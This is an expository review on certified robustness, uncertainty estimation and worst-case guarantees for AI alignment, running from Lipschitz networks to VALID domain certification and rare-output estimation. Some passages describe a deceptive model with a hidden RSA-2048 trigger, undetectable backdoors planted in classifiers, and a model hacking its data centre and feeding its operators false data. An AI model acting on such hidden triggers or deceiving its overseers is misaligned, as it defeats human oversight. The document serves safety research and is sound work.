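DDU was the best at detecting inputs from other datasets but the worst at recognising its own errors. On the driving scenes, it did slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that DDU measures how unusual the features are without considering the prediction. Unusual scenes are not always the hardest to label. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from the prediction, did better. Postels and colleagues conclude that it was the only method of this family that consistently beat an ordinary network, although the two performed almost equally on the driving scenes.

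Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the bi-Lipschitz constraints in DUQ, SNGP and DDU. They found no clear relationship between stronger constraints and better uncertainty estimates, either for recognising errors or for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Stronger constraints should have given better estimates if the constraints were responsible for good ones. They suspect the problem is that the constraints preserve ℓ2 distance, which means little for images. If they are right, a tighter bound would preserve that distance more closely without improving the estimates.

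### Newer designs and language models

Researchers have nevertheless looked for tighter bounds. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose designer sets the overall upper and lower Lipschitz constants directly, instead of multiplying together a range for each layer. With this network as its feature extractor, DUQ does not need the gradient penalty. The network could provide a meaningful guarantee where the residual bound guarantees almost nothing, but it still relies on a distance between raw inputs.

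The older methods remain in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, includes both DUQ and DDU and describes DDU's features as "approximately bi-Lipschitz". *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a challenge for the whole approach. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, recommends such methods when speed is critical but repeats Postels and colleagues' warning that the methods' reliability depends on architecture and training details.

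The chatbot test is the main evidence on language. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to sort requests among 150 services, such as weather reports, and then added 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them. SNGP's score of 0.969 is a good result for a practical problem, but it is not certified. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the residual bound does not apply to a standard transformer. The fixed list of services also made "out of scope" easy to define. A general-purpose assistant has no such list, and its developers want it to handle many requests that nobody anticipated.

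### Certifying low confidence around an unfamiliar input

A detector that is accurate on ordinary unfamiliar inputs can still fail against an attacker, who can search for a small change that makes the model confident about a meaningless image. Certified out-of-distribution detection rules out such changes within a ball of radius ε around an unfamiliar input z, by proving that the model's confidence stays below some limit for every input in the ball.

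The methods for certifying classifiers can provide the proof. Suppose that all ten class scores are equal at z and that the network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. Within a radius of 0.5, no score can pull ahead of another by more than 0.5 × √2, or 0.707. The model's confidence in any class is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-0.707}} \approx 0.18$$

If the system acts only when confidence exceeds 50%, no change to the input within the ball can make it act. An upper bound on the model's sensitivity is enough to prove this, because the model is already uncertain about the original input.

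In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein trained classifiers this way, using interval bound propagation to keep worst-case confidence low around a large collection of unfamiliar images. In 2022, they moved the certified part into a separate detector that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar, and combined it with an ordinary classifier through the formula at the start of this section. If q is provably below 0.1 throughout the ball, then with ten classes the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.19 (0.1 + 0.9/10), whatever the classifier outputs. This design is attractive because the large network can stay as accurate as before and only the detector has to be verifiable.

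The guarantee is still local, covering only small changes to inputs that the detector already recognises as unfamiliar. If the model is confident about some new kind of input, there is nothing to certify. As with certified accuracy, a high certified rate on one collection of images does not guarantee a high rate on images from a source that the developers did not think to include.

### New inputs and new situations

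Whether an input is unfamiliar in a way that matters depends on facts that the training data may not contain. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a model with two input measurements, only one of which affects the label. The other has always been close to zero, but one day it is 1,000. If it is a medical reading, the model should probably flag it, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the model should ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases. Forcing the network to stay sensitive to every change in its input would catch the medical case, but it could also make classification less accurate.

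Surface and meaning differ more in text, as in the two opposite restaurant reviews that differ by one letter. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues prove that a bound on surface distance still implies a bound on distance in meaning. The second bound is looser by the factor by which the two distances differ at that point, so it is weakest where the wording is most misleading.

These methods can be valuable in narrow systems where unusual measurements do signal trouble. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict how individual infants would respond to a treatment. Referring the 10% of cases with the most uncertain predictions to an expert left an average error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 when a random 10% were referred.

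For a frontier model that acts on people's behalf, the danger often lies outside the input. "Delete the old backups" is an ordinary instruction, but following it is disastrous if last night's new backup failed and nobody has told the model. A detector that examines only the instruction cannot flag this. Intent is just as hard to detect, because someone who wants a phishing email can word the request like a legitimate one for marketing copy. Meanwhile, a harmless question in a rare dialect may look highly unfamiliar. A model can also behave badly on inputs that closely resemble its training data, where these methods are designed to make it confident.

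## From perturbed inputs to catastrophic behaviour

A familiar, unperturbed instruction like "Delete the old backups" can lead to disaster. A guarantee that rules out this kind of failure has to limit what the model may do on any input. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have wanted such guarantees for years, and some saw certified robustness as a possible route to them.

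### Why the worst case matters

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance in training is not enough for a powerful system, because a bad failure may do irreversible damage before anyone can step in. A system that does well on average may still fail on a new kind of input, or fail too rarely for the problem to show up in training.

When a mistake does little harm, developers can correct the model afterwards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that continued training during deployment may be enough in these low-stakes settings. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the high-stakes problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". The model has to reject catastrophic options when they arise, and developers cannot safely test whether it will by offering it real ones.

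A clean training record is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model behaved acceptably on all N training inputs, that inputs in use come from the same distribution, and that we began with no idea of its failure rate (formally, a uniform prior). The chance of at least one unacceptable act in M uses is then

$$\frac{M}{N + M + 1}$$

After a million clean training inputs, this probability is about 50% for a million uses and 99.9% for a billion. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which uses this kind of model, concludes that we can feel fairly safe only if the number of uses (M) is much smaller than the number of training inputs (N). For popular AI systems, M is much larger than N.

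Rare failures turn up in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always picked the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Christiano separates benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but he hopes malign ones can be avoided. A classifier that misreads an altered stop sign fails benignly, and nearly all the models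 that norm-ball certificates protect would fail the same way.

He concedes that the line is not always sharp. A system might estimate people's preferences slightly wrong and then search every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its estimate. It would start with a simple error and end up optimising capably against people's interests.

### Verification as a search with a stronger attacker

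The usual remedy is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model fail and then trains on them. This search always misses some failures. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years, while a deployed model encounters far more situations than any training run includes.

Verification would prove that no failure exists, but Christiano names two obstacles to it. The first is complexity, since it is very hard to prove anything about a network that does interesting computation. The second is specification, since it is unclear what to prove.

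He treats verification as the dual of adversarial training, in the mathematical sense that one searches for a bad input and the other proves that the search must fail. An attacker needs only one bad input, but the most direct proof that none exists checks every input and is exponentially long. To shorten the proof, the prover gives an imaginary attacker more freedom than any real attacker has. If the imaginary attacker fails, real ones fail too, and well-chosen extra freedom makes that failure much easier to prove.

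Interval bound propagation works this way. In the small example of max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the true maximum sum was 1 but the interval bound was 2, because interval arithmetic in effect lets the attacker set each unit separately. A single addition is enough to prove a specification that the sum stays below 3, but the bound is too loose to prove that it stays below 1.5, even though that is also true. Proofs that take little compute work only when the specification leaves enough room above the true maximum.

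Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that specification looked like a deal-breaker, because a central difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write down what they want. Christiano had suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, so that verification would carry the slow model's reliability over to a fast one. Shah thought this possible in theory, but most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that ratio to grow in more complex environments.

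Christiano answered that the cost of verification depends on the property being verified. The property may be easy to satisfy, meaning it holds for a random network, or for some network close to any given one. A random network, for instance, writes gibberish and so never writes a working computer virus. If the property is easy to satisfy and the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the cost of training. Shah agreed that cost was not a clear obstruction.

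This answers the point about compute better than the point about specification. It gives a reason to think that proofs requiring little compute might exist, but no way to find them. Training also removes the incompetence that made the random network safe. A model that can write good software has most of the skill needed to write a virus, so a proof can no longer rely on the model being unable to write one.

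### The two guarantees compared

For a classifier F and a given input x, a norm-ball certificate states that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'$$

For a model M and a set C of catastrophic outputs, the alignment argument calls for

$$M(x) \notin C \quad \text{for every } x$$

The new guarantee is global. It covers every possible input, not just those within some radius of a starting input, so it applies even when a user can type anything. A global guarantee can't require the output to stay constant around each input, because if every possible image had a certified ball of some fixed radius, neighbouring balls would overlap and the classifier would have to give every image the same answer.

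The guarantee therefore tests each output against an absolute predicate instead of requiring outputs to stay constant. This removes a weakness of norm-ball certificates, which can be valid even when the model is confidently wrong. But the guarantee's value now depends on how C is defined. A model that refuses every request also satisfies the guarantee, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

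The output also changes, from one label to a sequence of actions. Deleting a file is harmless if a copy exists, but disastrous if an earlier step destroyed the copy. C therefore has to contain whole sequences of inputs and actions, in which each input depends on the model's earlier actions, as well as the effects of those actions on the world. This is why proposals for guaranteed safe AI include a mathematical world model. If the guarantee is only probabilistic, the number of steps also matters, because a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per step allows up to 0.1% over a million steps.

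The mathematics carries over better than these differences suggest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the set of all possible images is an ℓ∞ ball with radius 0.5, centred on a uniform grey image. Bound propagation can start from that ball and check any simple condition on the outputs. Katz and colleagues already proved aircraft specifications that covered wide ranges of inputs.

But computed bounds loosen as the starting set grows, even for tiny networks. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved that it did so for a square covering 49% of that region, but not for the next square Agarwal tried, which covered 64%. For the whole region, the bounds guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. Part of this shortfall may come from the network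 rather than the method, because Agarwal did not train the network to be verifiable, and with 95% accuracy it may break the rule somewhere.

### Specifications for more than small changes

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) described a DeepMind programme that aimed to widen what certification covers. The researchers defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. Their example specifications included robustness to small changes, consistency with the laws of physics, and constraints that prevent catastrophic failures. They planned to search for violations, train models to satisfy specifications, and prove that the models satisfied them.

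The search for failures moved furthest from norm balls in work on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In one study, adversarial search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed. In a separate study, agents that matched people's average performance at navigating mazes completely failed to reach the goal in some surprisingly simple ones.

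Kohli and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds, which are quick enough to compute at every training step, and adjusted the weights to shrink the worst violation that the bounds allowed. Their main results still concerned small changes to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They wrote that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and proposed that future systems learn specifications from human feedback. A proof would then show that a system meets the learned specification, including any mistakes in it.

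### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability using people instead of a formal specification. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) treated a story continuation in which someone is injured as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a candidate fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any candidate that seemed to introduce a new injury.

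In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan how Redwood's work differed from ordinary robustness research. Academic researchers usually want an image classifier to make no errors when an image is changed imperceptibly. Redwood wanted a model never to show one particular behaviour on any input, so attackers could write whatever they liked.

The classifier was first trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that it missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested substitutes.

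Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to reject any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. It then rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could try again. Readers comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, so the caution barely reduced quality. An absolute predicate allows this caution because wrongly rejecting an output does almost no harm. A classifier that has to choose between a stop sign and a speed limit can't be cautious in this way, because neither answer is safe by default.

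The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a random test set, and the version without adversarial training also missed two. But adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that a researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the continuation through. Redwood Research judged that the project had fallen well short of its goal, and suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the project's attacks.

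They also blamed the choice of task. The classifier could fail just by not understanding that a sentence described an injury, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. Redwood Research proposed studying "competent catastrophes" instead, which only a capable model can cause, such as hacking the data centre that runs it and feeding the operators false data. A model can avoid these by not doing them. Christiano thought a property this easy to satisfy might take little effort to verify, though Redwood's project didn't test that.

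Certification might at least have helped with measurement. Across 100,033 labelled excerpts, the best classifier had two misses and the worst had three, so Ziegler and colleagues suggested adapting relaxation methods from certified robustness to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Moving the attack inside the model

A search over inputs cannot find a failure if the searcher cannot construct its trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. It misbehaves only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Checking proposed factors takes one multiplication, but no known method could find them at the time. Training would never produce the trigger, but someone might publish the factors after deployment.

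The post develops Christiano's solution, which is to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it, for instance "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input. It should be easy for the adversary to name a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists, and easy for a good model to behave well on all pseudo-inputs. In the post, the model's penalty is the probability that the situation arises in use, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably when it does.

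Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input. An overseer would have to infer that probability from the model's internal workings, so the proposal depends on tools that can interpret those workings and that the model cannot deceive.

Latent adversarial training is a simpler version that researchers can run today. Split the network into a first part h, which turns the input into internal activations, and a second part g, which turns those into an output. Training then minimises the worst loss near the activations:

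$$\min_{g,\,h}\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(g(h(x) + \delta)\big)$$

This is a norm ball around the activations instead of the pixels. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the method can work even when searching over inputs is hard. If the deceptive model represents "factors present" as a direction in its activations, the adversary can add that direction without factoring anything.

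The radius is hard to choose. In many language models, a final normalisation step limits each token's vector of d components to a length of about √d. With d = 4,096, a ball of radius 128 around one such vector contains every vector that any text could produce at that point. A proof over that ball would cover every prompt, but it would fail because the ball also contains vectors that lead to practically every word the model can write. Christiano warns more generally that an adversary with too much power over the internals can trivially cause a catastrophe. A smaller ball avoids this problem but may miss activations that real inputs produce. Whatever the radius, training only searches the ball for bad points, so it yields no certificate.

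### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, so that a medical assistant, say, cannot help with tax fraud. The method proves a guarantee about the model's output that holds for all prompts, whereas certificates for small edits to a prompt cover only texts within some radius of a given one.

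Their method, VALID, uses a capable model L and a small guide model G that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x. VALID accepts it if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

and otherwise asks L for another, up to T times, before it declines to answer. For every prompt x, the chance that the combined system M outputs y is then at most

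$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The bound holds because each try produces y with probability L(y | x), and the acceptance rule accepts y only if that probability is at most 2ᵏᴺ G(y). G does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise the bound by changing the prompt.

For a ten-token answer with k = 3 and T = 1, the bound is (8/1,000)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²¹, if the answer is off the subject and G gives each token a probability of 1/1,000. If the answer is on the subject and G gives each token a probability of 1/5, the bound is (8/5)¹⁰, or about 110. A bound above 1 does not restrict a probability, so the useful answer can pass.

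Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as L and a 184-million-parameter guide. The model scored 73.4% on a standard benchmark without the filter. It scored 66.7% when the filter held the probability of each off-topic answer in their test set below 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. They estimate that a service handling ten requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹, between those two settings, to keep such answers to one a year.

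The bound applies to one exact text at a time, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. If 40 words in an answer each have one interchangeable synonym, the answer has 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion. If the bound on each version is 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 110, which doesn't limit the chance of getting one of them because a probability can't exceed 1. Longer texts often have far smaller bounds, so the sum may still be useful. However, Emde and colleagues call it intractable and certify only against a finite sample of off-topic answers.

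The guide model, G, also scores an answer without taking the question as input, so "Once a year" gets the same score whether it is a good answer about filing tax returns or a bad one about showering. Emde and colleagues add that G probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model from discussing other subjects but cannot align it. A medical assistant could still recommend a fatal dose, because that answer would be on topic.

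For a narrow product this is a real guarantee, and it required no analysis of the large model's weights because the system was designed to make the proof easy. A similar guarantee is harder to get for a general-purpose assistant, because its permitted subjects include chemistry, biology and computer security. A guide trained on those subjects might assign dangerous answers a high enough probability to make the bound useless.

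### Estimating rare outputs

When nobody can prove that a catastrophe is impossible, it would help to know how likely it is. Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate such small probabilities in transformers of one, two and four layers. They used particular next tokens as a stand-in for the catastrophe, each with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ under a stated distribution of inputs. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

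Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then weights them to correct for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common, that input counts for a thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. One version splits the model's internal vectors into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so 65,536 real samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

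Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because of cases like the RSA trigger. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, and it also misses failures that no search can find. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might remove them.

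These are estimates, not bounds, and can be wrong in either direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. When the rare event is a catastrophe, an estimate of zero is more dangerous than an overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. For example, nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance have a combined probability of one in a billion. The method was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but they too tested it only on small transformers.

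Work on larger models has required other simplifications. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated rare-event probabilities for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. They used an excessively long answer as the rare event and drew prompts from an artificial distribution over token strings, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

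Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would answer individual requests harmfully. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the answers, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Local robustness matters here too, because we can infer little about one wording from a measurement on another unless something limits how fast the probability can change as the wording changes.

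A low average probability of catastrophic behaviour does not rule out that an attacker who chooses the input could cause it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. But if a prompt is 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, each possible prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. To rule out a single prompt that causes catastrophic behaviour, an estimate of the average probability would have to be reliable and smaller than that.

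### Whether impossibility results rule out proofs

Agarwal argues that certifying alignment over an open-ended set of inputs is impossible in principle. According to Agarwal's two theorems, no verifier can at once be sound (it certifies no misaligned system), complete (it rejects no aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model).

One theorem rests on Katz and colleagues' result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, any sound and complete verifier must be slow on some networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes verification undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always give the correct answer. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

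The other theorem relies on the fact that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries none of those inputs cannot tell the two systems apart.

That proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by testing it. A verifier that reads the weights can find θ there and answer immediately. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates are computed from the weights, and a single calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The theorem is a sound objection to treating test results as proof, but it does not apply to these methods.

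The computational theorem also leaves a gap, because developers don't need a complete verifier. They need one system that is capable, safe and certified, and they can discard any safe systems that their verifier can't certify. Agarwal contrasts alignment with sorting algorithms, which people can prove correct. But Rice's theorem applies to sorting too, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts. Programmers can prove particular sorting programs correct because they write them in a way that makes the proof possible.

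Developers can likewise build or train networks to be verifiable. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a norm-ball certificate requires only the gap between the top two scores, even though ReLU networks are hard to verify in general. VALID also gives a bound for every prompt with little computation. The difficulty of verifying arbitrary networks therefore need not apply to networks designed for verification. Agarwal accepts that sound and fast proofs are achievable over bounded regions, and treats the size of those regions as the open question.

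In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier. Anyone with the secret key can then change any input slightly to flip the classifier's answer. In one construction, the model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. No efficient tester who only queries the model can find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. For some simple kinds of network, an efficient tester cannot detect the backdoor even by reading the weights.

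A sound certifier would never certify the backdoored model as robust, because small input changes can flip its answers. If nobody can efficiently distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, an efficient certifier must also fail to certify almost all of the honest ones. So the hardness does apply to networks produced by those particular training procedures. A buyer can avoid it by insisting on a network that comes with a proof of robustness, and has good reason to, since ordinary testing would miss the backdoor.

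None of these theorems determines how much capability a network must lose for its robustness to be provable. With current methods the loss can be large. The language model that Newhouse and colleagues constrained to a Lipschitz bound of 10 was only about half as accurate as an ordinary one.

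## How far certified accuracy has scaled

Image classifiers provide the clearest record of how much accuracy a network loses when its robustness has to be provable. Researchers have reported certified accuracy on the same few datasets for years, and since January 2026 those results have included a network with two billion parameters.

### The deterministic record

The largest of these networks use Lipschitz bounds. One ordinary run of the network gives a certificate that is certain to hold, apart from rounding errors. Until 2023 this worked only on small images. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first deterministic results for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The paper's network, LiResNet, can certify all 50,000 validation images in under a minute.

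Depth had been the obstacle to scaling, partly because the usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of a residual block x + g(x) is loose. LiResNet makes g a single convolution and puts the nonlinear steps between blocks, so each block is a linear map whose Lipschitz constant can be estimated closely. On CIFAR-10, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. A plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18.

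Two later networks build their layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025). LipNeXt, the largest network, comes from *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026). Some of the networks were also trained on synthetic images from a generative model.

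| Year | Network | Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 49M | Yes | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| 2025 | BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | LiResNet | ImageNet | 36/255 | 86M | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
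| 2025 | BRONet | ImageNet | 36/255 | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 2B | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The LipNeXt paper lists the LiResNet result on ImageNet with 51 million parameters, but LiResNet's own paper gives 86 million.)

The LipNeXt paper reports gains over earlier work on ImageNet of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point gain holds only against networks trained without synthetic images. BRONet trained with synthetic images comes within 0.5 points of LipNeXt, with about a twenty-third of the parameters. The 8-point gain is over a LiResNet that certified 14.2% and was about forty times smaller. But LipNeXt's ImageNet results use no synthetic images, which helped both BRONet and LiResNet, so its 41.2% at radius 36/255 may understate what the architecture can do.

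LipNeXt's ImageNet result still appears to be the record for deterministic certification. Brau and colleagues mention no larger certified classifier or higher figure in their October 2026 tutorial.

### How LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters

Most earlier networks of this kind learn an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every training step, which is expensive. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and moves them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. Each step updates a weight matrix W to

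$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,e^{A}, \qquad A^\top = -A$$

The exponential of such an A is always a rotation, so W stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and I + A + A²/2 is close enough. The errors still build up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The network also has to move information between parts of the image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in each block. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. LipNeXt avoids attention, which still lacks tight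 bounds. When Hu, Zou and colleagues put a Lipschitz version of attention into their own network, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet.

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Training it for 400 passes, the number used for LiResNet, would take about five days. Frontier models are trained with far more computation, so the results to date don't show what certified accuracy would be possible at that scale.

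Part of the speed comes from training in a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's bound is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray found counterexamples to a formally verified certifier, which show that rounding can make such certificates false.

### Returns from size

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson measured the effect of model size by training LipNeXt models of different widths on 400 of ImageNet's classes at radius 1. All the models had 32 layers, and their parameter count grows with the square of the width.

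| Parameters (approximate) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 128M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Increasing the parameter count 16-fold (four doublings) raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points, or about 1.8 points per doubling. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Clean accuracy rose faster, by 11.2 points, so the gap between the two widened from 17.6 to 21.7 points.

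Adding depth raised certified accuracy much less than adding width. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 quadrupled the parameters but raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Quadrupling the parameters through width instead raised it to 30.0%.

The full dataset, with all 1,000 classes, is harder. The one-billion-parameter network reached 21.1% certified accuracy on it at radius 1, and doubling the network's size added 1.3 points at that radius and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. Hu, Zou and colleagues had seen a similar effect with LiResNet. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version by about 10 points, but lowered both the clean and certified accuracy of the certified version by about 30. They suggest that a robust network has to keep a margin between every pair of classes, which gets harder as classes are added. Some ImageNet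 photographs also have wrong labels or show several objects, so no single label is clearly right.

If each further doubling of the parameter count added 0.9 points, certifying half of ImageNet at radius 36/255 would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters. At radius 1, with 1.3 points per doubling, it would take 21 doublings, or about five quadrillion parameters. Each estimate is a crude extrapolation from a single doubling, not a forecast. But the second is so large that increasing model size alone looks like a poor way to get certificates at radius 1.

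### Returns from data and computation

A larger network can do worse if the training data stays the same. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to overfitting, in which the network learns wide margins around its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

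Three changes to BRONet's design and training objective raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 37.6%. Adding two million synthetic images produced a bigger gain than those changes combined, raising it to 40.7%.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how certified accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on parts of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller parts so that every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. The networks were large enough for the data they had, since one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at radius 1, but did far worse on the test images.

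They explain the need for data with a constructed example. Each input has many large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule maps the combination of large features to the label, and the sign of the tiny feature also gives the label. An ordinary classifier can get every label right by reading the tiny feature. A robust classifier can't rely on that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to learn the rule from examples. With 16 large features there are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. Any learner can only guess the labels of the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but finding it would take an enormous amount of data.

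CIFAR-10 is a similar but less extreme case. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly. Much of the information ordinary classifiers use therefore lies in directions where a small perturbation can erase it.

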